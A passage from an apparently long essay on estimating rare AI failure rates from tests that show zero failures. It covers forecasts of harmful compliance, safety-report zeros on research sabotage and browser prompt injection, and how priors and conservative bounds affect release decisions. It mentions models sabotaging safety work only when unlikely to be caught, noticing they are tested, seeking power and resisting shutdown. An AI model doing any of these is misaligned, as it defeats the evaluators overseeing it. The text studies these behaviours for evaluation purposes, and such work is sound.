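which rises with p. In a test of m queries, a share 1/m score at least as high as the top query, 2/m at least as high as the second, and so on. Using only the ten highest scores, they fit the line

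ln(share) = aψ + b

and find the score at which the share equals 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. This score gives the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has p = 10⁻⁴, the tenth riskiest has p = 10⁻⁶, and the line passes through both. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from −4 to −2.67 to −1.78. The forecast is about 2 × 10⁻³ for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7 × 10⁻² for the riskiest of 100,000. The exponent approaches zero but never reaches it, so every forecast stays below 1.

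The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows. Under broad conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. They justify this assumption by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training, so the main evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

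To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, so the typical queries determined the forecast for the extreme ones.

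The extrapolation from the ten riskiest queries was too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit was too low 72% of the time. In forecasts of how often a model would choose actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, over sets of ten multiple-choice questions, the figures were about 22% and 80%. Jones and colleagues single out underestimates because such errors give developers a false sense of security.

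The extrapolation's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. But 72% of the extrapolation's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose probability exceeds a high threshold, in cases where the true share was below 1/m. A typical test set then contains no such query, so counting gives an estimate of zero. The extrapolation was off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the log-normal fit by about 4,500. All of these tests used deployments no more than 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, with queries from the same source.

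### Floors, defaults and exclusions

All three studies had to deal with zeros that remained. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided them by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, directly from the model's token probabilities. This probability is positive even when the sentence would almost never appear in samples, but it does not count other ways of giving the same information.

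To capture the other wordings, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 random answers per query and counting the useful ones. Some estimates were again zero. A zero estimate has a score of minus infinity, so it cannot help fit a line. For any substance with fewer than ten nonzero estimates, they drew 500 answers per query instead. They could not use the log-normal fit because too many queries had probabilities too small to measure. The line still worked well, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for reusing the highest probability in the test. But the method does not have enough points to fit a line if fewer than ten queries ever produce a harmful answer.

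Angell and colleagues excluded requests that had no harmful answer in the 10,000 reference samples and raised any estimate below 10⁻⁶ to that value. They scored each method by the average logarithm of the ratio between its estimate and the reference, so without a floor a single zero would make the average infinite. The choice of floor also affects how much better importance sampling appears to be than naive sampling. If p = 10⁻³, naive sampling with 500 answers returns zero 61% of the time. The 10⁻⁶ floor turns each zero into an error of three orders of magnitude, and a floor of 10⁻⁹ would make it six.

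The exclusion removes the rarest cases, about four-fifths of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. It also distorts some of the cases that remain. A request with p = 2 × 10⁻⁵ has an 18% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in the reference samples. If it does, the reference estimate is at least 10⁻⁴, five times too high, and a perfect estimate would look like an underestimate. Reference estimates are uncertain even for more common events. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³ (the paper misprints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴).

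Pernice and Aranguri assign a default of 10⁻⁶ when fewer than two blends produce any compliance, which happened for fewer than 1 in 100 requests. Under AUROC, the default affects only how those requests rank, but under a ratio loss its exact value would matter. Their stopping rule probably has more effect. They test blends progressively closer to the original model, stop at the first one with no compliant answers, and leave it out of the fit. A blend with a true compliance rate of 0.3% has a 26% chance of producing a compliant answer in 100 tries, and its measured rate is then at least 1%. Keeping the blends that happen to produce one and dropping the others makes the fitted line too flat, so its forecasts for the original model will tend to be too high.

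### Zeros in published safety reports

Evaluators also publish zeros as findings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which placed four models, including GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. The institute looked for sabotage of safety research and found no instances. The paper gives no upper bound on the rate of sabotage, and no total number of trials from which a reader could calculate one.

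Even with that number, the rule of three would need adjusting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus version often refused the work, and a model that refuses a task has little opportunity to sabotage it. The model running the simulation could also rewind a conversation and try again, so one scenario could produce several related conversations.

The zero also depends on human judgment. A judge model flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage, and people who reviewed some of these found only false alarms. If they had reviewed 20, for instance, up to 14% of the flagged conversations could still be real sabotage at 95% confidence. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. The Opus version mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it.

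Developers report zeros in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests before release. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, reports that these attacks succeeded in 0% of 129 test scenarios for agents that use a browser. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate would be 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. A model that failed in 2% of browser scenarios would still have about a 7% chance of no failures in 129.

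A model can also show no failures in one setting and fail often in another. VentureBeat reported that prompt injection against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a coding setting. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 86% after only ten. Success therefore depended heavily on the scenario, and 200 attempts gave much less information than 200 independent trials. The same may be true of the coding setting, in which case the 1.5% upper bound calculated by assuming independence is too low.

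Reporting a bound takes little space. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), an engineering paper, tested software that turns plain English into SysMLv2, a formal language for describing engineered systems. After repeated automatic correction, all 604 test cases passed. The paper gives an exact one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate, which it applies only to cases drawn from the same mixture of four models. If the 604 cases were the same 151 prompts given to each model, and difficult prompts made all four fail together, the bound would be closer to 2%.

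## Choosing a number when a missed catastrophe costs more than a false alarm

A developer whose model has passed every test, and who may also have a bound on its failure probability p, still has to decide whether to release it. Suppose the model has passed 10,000 independent tests without a failure, and users will run it a million times after release on inputs like those in the tests. The naive estimate of p is zero, which gives a forecast of no failures. The estimates used in place of zero give forecasts of about 4 to 300 failures, and the choice between them can decide whether the developer releases the model.

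### Forecasting a million uses

The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the mean of the developer's beliefs about p. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 1/10,002, so the developer should expect about 100 failures. The Jeffreys prior gives about 50. Someone who takes the rule-of-three limit, 3/10,000, as the actual rate would expect 300.

The last figure is an upper limit. Under the uniform prior, there is about a 95% chance of 300 or fewer failures, and the expected number is a third of that. The rule of three carries over to a count of future failures only when the uses far outnumber the tests. For a second run of the same size as the clean test, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, suggest a limit of 4 events instead of the 3 that some statisticians had treated as a 95% limit. Chance variation in the second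 run adds to the uncertainty about p, so the real confidence for a limit of 3 is between 87.5% and 93.75%.

The chance of at least one failure needs a separate calculation. If the developer knew p, the chance that N uses would all go well would be (1 − p)^N. Since p is unknown, the developer averages this over the posterior. After n clean tests and a uniform prior, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, so the chance of no failures is

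∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^n · (1 − p)^N dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. With 10,000 tests and a million uses this is about 1%, which leaves a 99% chance of at least one failure. For a prior with an event pseudocount of a, the chance of no failures is approximately (n/(n + N))^a. The Jeffreys prior has a = 1/2, so the chance of no failures is about √0.0099, or 10%, and the chance of at least one is 90%.

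Under the uniform prior, reducing the chance of any failure to 1% would take 99 clean tests for every future use, or 99 million tests here.

Few developers hold beliefs like these about a rare failure. Suppose instead that a developer gives a 90% chance that the model is sound, with p = 10⁻⁹, and a 10% chance that something went wrong in training and p = 10⁻⁴. A sound model would almost certainly pass all 10,000 tests, and a faulty one would pass them with probability (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000, or about 0.368. After the clean test, the chance that the model is faulty is therefore

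(0.1 × 0.368)/(0.1 × 0.368 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 3.9%.

In a million uses, a faulty model would fail about 100 times and a sound one about 0.001 times. Weighted by how likely the model is to be faulty or sound, the expected number of failures is 3.9. The chance of at least one failure is 4.0%, and almost all of it comes from the small chance that the model is faulty.

The tests are most misleading about faults with failure rates between one in a million and one in 10,000, because a model with such a fault can easily pass the tests and still fail in use. If a faulty model had p = 10⁻³, it would almost never pass, and the chance of any failure after a clean test would be only 0.1%. If it had p = 10⁻⁵, it would pass 90% of the time and then almost certainly fail in use, so the chance of any failure after a clean test would be 9%.

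### When a 4% chance justifies delay

Suppose the developer can delay the release, and the delay would uncover and fix whatever is wrong. If a single catastrophe would do all the damage, the expected loss from releasing now is 4% of the cost of that catastrophe. Delay is then worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than about 25 times as much as the delay. For a $1 billion catastrophe, the developer should be willing to spend up to $40 million on delay. If the delay would catch only half of the faulty models, the threshold rises to about 50 times the cost of the delay.

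| Belief about p | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Delay is worthwhile if a catastrophe costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 0 | 0 | (never worthwhile) |
| 90% sound, 10% faulty before testing | 3.9 | 4.0% | 25 times the delay |
| Jeffreys prior | 50 | 90% | 1.1 times the delay |
| Uniform prior | 100 | 99% | 1.01 times the delay |
| Rate taken as 3/n | 300 | almost 100% | the delay itself |

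Above a ratio of 25, every row except the zero estimate favors delay, so a developer facing a very large harm doesn't need to decide which of these priors is right. Between about 1.1 and 25, the vague priors favor delay, but the developer's own beliefs favor release.

The threshold depends heavily on the developer's original 10% chance of a fault. The ratio would be 3.7 if that chance were 50%, and over 200 if it were 1%.

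More testing may be better than a long delay. A faulty model would have a 98% chance of failing at least once in another 40,000 tests. If the model passed them all, the chance that it is faulty would fall from 3.9% to 0.07%.

### When the mean is enough

If every failure does the same harm and the harms add up, the expected harm is the number of uses times the harm per failure times the mean of p. The mean is the only part of the developer's beliefs about p that matters. In the worked decision, the expected harm is 3.9 times the harm of one failure, so delay is worthwhile if one failure does more than about a quarter as much harm as the delay.

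The same reasoning applies to one person facing a small risk of death or illness. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare two chemicals in *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article on how US agencies assess health risks. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000. A regulator who looks only at the worst case would choose A, but B's overall risk is half as large, at 1 in 20,000. The person either gets cancer or does not, so a dislike of gambling gives no reason to prefer A.

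The mean of p is not enough when one failure is ruinous, or when the developer would withdraw the model after the first failure, because later failures then never happen. In the worked decision, the mean is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Someone who treated that as the known rate would put the chance of at least one failure in a million uses at 1 − e^(−3.9), or 98%, when it is really 4%. The estimate is too high because the expected failures are concentrated in the unlikely case that the model is faulty, when it would fail about a hundred times. With only 100 uses, the mean would be enough, since even a faulty model would have only a 1% chance of failing and the chance of any failure would be almost exactly proportional to p.

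Winkler and colleagues point out that planning further tests also requires the whole distribution. Treating the mean as the known rate gives a 15% chance of finding a failure in 40,000 more tests, but the actual chance is 3.9%.

Between these cases are harms that grow faster than the number of failures. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention observers who argue that the public perceives the loss from an accident as rising with the square of the number killed. If the loss in the worked decision rose with the square of the number of failures, the expected loss would be about 20 times the expected loss at a known rate of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Nichols and Zeckhauser are very skeptical that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths, and they add that even if this were true, it would be no reason to inflate the probability.

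### The argument against cautious inputs

Winkler and colleagues argue against reporting 3/n or choosing a vague prior to guard against a missed catastrophe. They reason that people usually want p for a further calculation, such as a diagnosis or a decision. A high value of p is cautious only if it makes the final answer more alarming, and in some calculations it does the opposite. Whoever supplies p often cannot know which calculations will use it, and so cannot know whether a high or a low value is more cautious.

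Vague priors do not avoid the problem, because different vague priors give different estimates after a test with no failures. Winkler and colleagues conclude that testers should report their actual beliefs about p as a full distribution, and let each user take from it the number their question requires.

*Casey's Problem* (Smith and Winkler, 1999) describes a newborn who had a screening program's first positive result. Casey's doctor put the chance that she had the enzyme disorder at 80% to 90% and described the test's false-positive rate as "essentially zero". If the rate were zero, a positive result would make the disorder certain, so here the zero estimate made the danger look greater. But the disorder was thought to affect only about 1 newborn in 250,000. Even at Smith and Winkler's posterior mean of 1 in 14,000 for the false-positive rate, false alarms would outnumber true cases by about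 18 to 1. At the rule-of-three rate of 3 in 13,000, they would do so by about 58 to 1.

Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy. Smith and Winkler note that this does not prove the doctor wrong, since a false alarm with a 10% to 20% chance sometimes happens. By the time the program had screened 93,000 newborns, it had produced two false positives, compared with about 21 expected from the rule-of-three figure and between six and seven from the posterior mean. Even the lower estimate was therefore probably too high.

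Smith and Winkler assessed whether the test was worth having by assigning a different cost to each kind of error. They valued Casey's life at $10 million and a false alarm at $1,700 ($1,500 for the parents' distress and $200 for follow-up tests). The expected loss per child was $20.67 without screening and $6.14 with it, a gain of $14.53 for a test that cost about $6.

The false-positive rate hardly affects that result. False alarms cost about 12 cents per child at a rate of 1 in 14,000 and 39 cents at the rule-of-three rate of 3 in 13,000. If each false alarm led to surgery and cost $50,000, though, screening would be worth its price at the lower rate but not at the higher one. An analyst who used the higher rate out of caution would then abandon a test that saves lives.

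Casey's case is less damaging to upper bounds in a release decision, where a higher p always makes release look worse, so the bound at least errs in a known direction. But the size of the bound doesn't depend on the stakes. A developer who uses 3/n forecasts 300 failures whether a failure would cost a thousand dollars or a billion. A developer who keeps the best estimate of 4% can compare it with the ratio of 25 and see whether the harm is large enough to justify not releasing.

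The letters about the paper were mainly about how much of this analysis a tester should do for the reader. Eddings proposed publishing the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the test result at every value of p, so that readers could apply their own beliefs. In the worked decision, a clean test is 2.7 times as probable if the model is sound as if it is faulty, so a reader who began with odds of 9 to 1 that the model was sound would end with about 24 to 1. Winkler and colleagues replied that this is a good idea but covers only part of the problem, because decisions usually have to be made and many readers cannot do the calculation. They want testers to commit to a prior, report the resulting probabilities and show how these change under other reasonable priors. Eddings had already agreed that decisions call for realistic priors. Browne wanted a more accurate version of 3/n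 for small samples, and Winkler and colleagues answered that a small sample makes it more important to think about the prior.

### The case for conservative numbers

The developer in the worked decision can cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from 4% to 0.5% by changing the prior chance of a fault from 10% to 1%, without running another test. A company that profits from early release has an interest in choosing the lower prior. An outsider cannot tell whether the company sincerely believes that prior, but anyone who knows the number of tests and failures can recompute the rule-of-three limit.

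Even disinterested people can choose priors that favor a conclusion without noticing. In *Operationalizing Data Analysis; Selecting Priors*, a set of university course slides, Akande compares four priors for the reaction rate of the new contrast agent in the earlier example. Each has its mean, median or most likely value at the old agent's rate of 0.15%. After 100 patients without a reaction, the chance that the new agent is at least as safe as the old one is 29%, 57%, 68% or 94%, depending on the prior. The prior that gives 94% is close to the one Winkler and colleagues used, and it already gave 88% before any patient had received the agent. Akande objects that this prior largely assumes the conclusion people hope for. The same objection applies to the developer who began 90% sure that the model was sound and ended 96% sure.

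The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, written by one member of an expert committee on behalf of a faction, defends high estimates in the regulation of pollutants. It argues that the public would rather overspend on safety than leave people exposed. Similarly, a traveler with a plane to catch allows for a longer line at the ticket counter because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early. Winkler and colleagues could accept this and still answer that the traveler should plan for the long line without changing the honest forecast of how long it will be.

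The appendix's argument about incentives is harder to answer. Its author thinks researchers put much more effort into showing that a risk is lower than regulators assume than into showing that it is higher. An agency can use that imbalance by starting from a plausible high estimate and lowering it as evidence accumulates. For AI, a rule that started from 3/n would give developers a reason to run more tests and publish the results. They would have much less reason to do so if they could start from their own low estimates.

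Finkel points out in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* that "best" estimates also contain value judgments about how bad it is to err in each direction. In the worked decision, the most likely value of p is 10⁻⁹, which gives a forecast of 0.001 failures, but the expected number is 3.9. An upper percentile can be just as misleading, since the 95% limit of the developer's beliefs is also 10⁻⁹. A calculation in the National Academies appendix shows that when an estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 25 in either direction, the mean is close to the 95th percentile, and with greater uncertainty the mean exceeds it.

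Finkel's remedy is nonetheless close to that of Winkler and colleagues. He would replace single numbers with the whole range of possible risks and their probabilities, though he warns that such analyses are expensive and that interested parties can manipulate them. A developer could reduce the danger of manipulation by publishing the number of tests and the 3/n limit alongside its own forecast. Readers could then see how much of the difference between the limit and the forecast came from the prior.

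### How caution multiplies

Analysts often estimate a risk by multiplying several uncertain quantities, and they may choose a cautious value for each. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk is the product of five factors and the analyst doubles every one, the result is 32 times too high. They also cite a study of a dry-cleaning fluid in which two plausible values for each of three factors gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. They write that regulators would pick the most cautious value at every step and so arrive at the highest estimate.

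In the worked decision, suppose the analyst uses 3/n as the failure rate, then doubles both the forecast number of uses and the harm per failure. The expected harm is then about 300 times higher than under the developer's own beliefs, though each step looks modest on its own.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, states the general result that multiplying the upper percentiles of independent factors gives a higher percentile of their product. For example, if two such factors are lognormally distributed and equally uncertain, the product of their 95% limits is the 99% limit of the combined risk. With five factors, it is the 99.99% limit.

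A high percentile may not be far above the mean, however. Finkel argues that uncertainties in risk analysis are often so lopsided that a few very high values pull up the mean. The table compares the product of five 95% limits with the mean risk under the same assumptions. An uncertainty of a factor of 2 means that the true value is between half and twice the median about two-thirds of the time.

| Uncertainty in each factor | One 95% limit divided by its mean | Product of five limits divided by the mean risk |
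|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 2.5 | 90 |
| Factor of 10 | 3.1 | 290 |
| Factor of 30 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

All three products are at the 99.99th percentile, but the one in the last row is still less than half the mean, so someone whose losses add up would need a higher number. Chained limits can therefore be much too cautious or not cautious enough, and the analyst cannot tell which without working out the distribution that the limits were supposed to replace.

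### What false alarms cost

Under the developer's beliefs, about 1 in 25 models with 10,000 clean tests is faulty. Delaying all of them holds back about 24 sound models for each faulty one stopped, and each delay keeps a useful product from people who would have benefited. The harm prevented by stopping the faulty model must outweigh the harm caused by all 25 delays, which is why the ratio in the worked decision is 25.

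A uniform rule such as 3/n also gives the same estimate for every model with the same number of clean tests, so it can't be used to decide which of them to delay. Inflating estimates by different amounts can be worse, because it can make the safer option look more dangerous. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may push people towards A.

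An inflated risk estimate similarly threatened a rule on leaded gasoline. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limit on lead, which it estimated would keep 150,000 children from having potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with more benzene, which causes cancer. Analysts had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers whose exposure was more than 1,000 times higher than the public's, while the lead estimate counted only harms documented near current levels. The rule survived because even the inflated benzene risk was small and further analysis found that the change would probably reduce benzene emissions overall.

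Officials may also learn to discount numbers they know are too high, as Nichols and Zeckhauser warn, and then fall back on political pressure or what an industry can afford.

The people harmed by a false alarm are often hard to identify, which makes the harm easy to ignore. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug relative to holding back a good one, partly to avoid blame. An AI company may have the opposite incentive, because it bears much of the cost of a delay, while a catastrophe would mostly harm others.

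Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer an estimator that overestimates, such as QLD, while users for whom false alarms are a serious problem may prefer one with less bias, such as GA-AMLS. By Winkler and colleagues' reasoning, an auditor would do better to correct the estimator's bias as far as possible and assign a greater loss to a missed catastrophe. But the auditor must know the bias to correct it, and this is seldom possible for events too rare to measure. An auditor who cannot correct the bias and fears underestimates has a reason to use QLD, provided that whoever receives the number knows it is probably too high.
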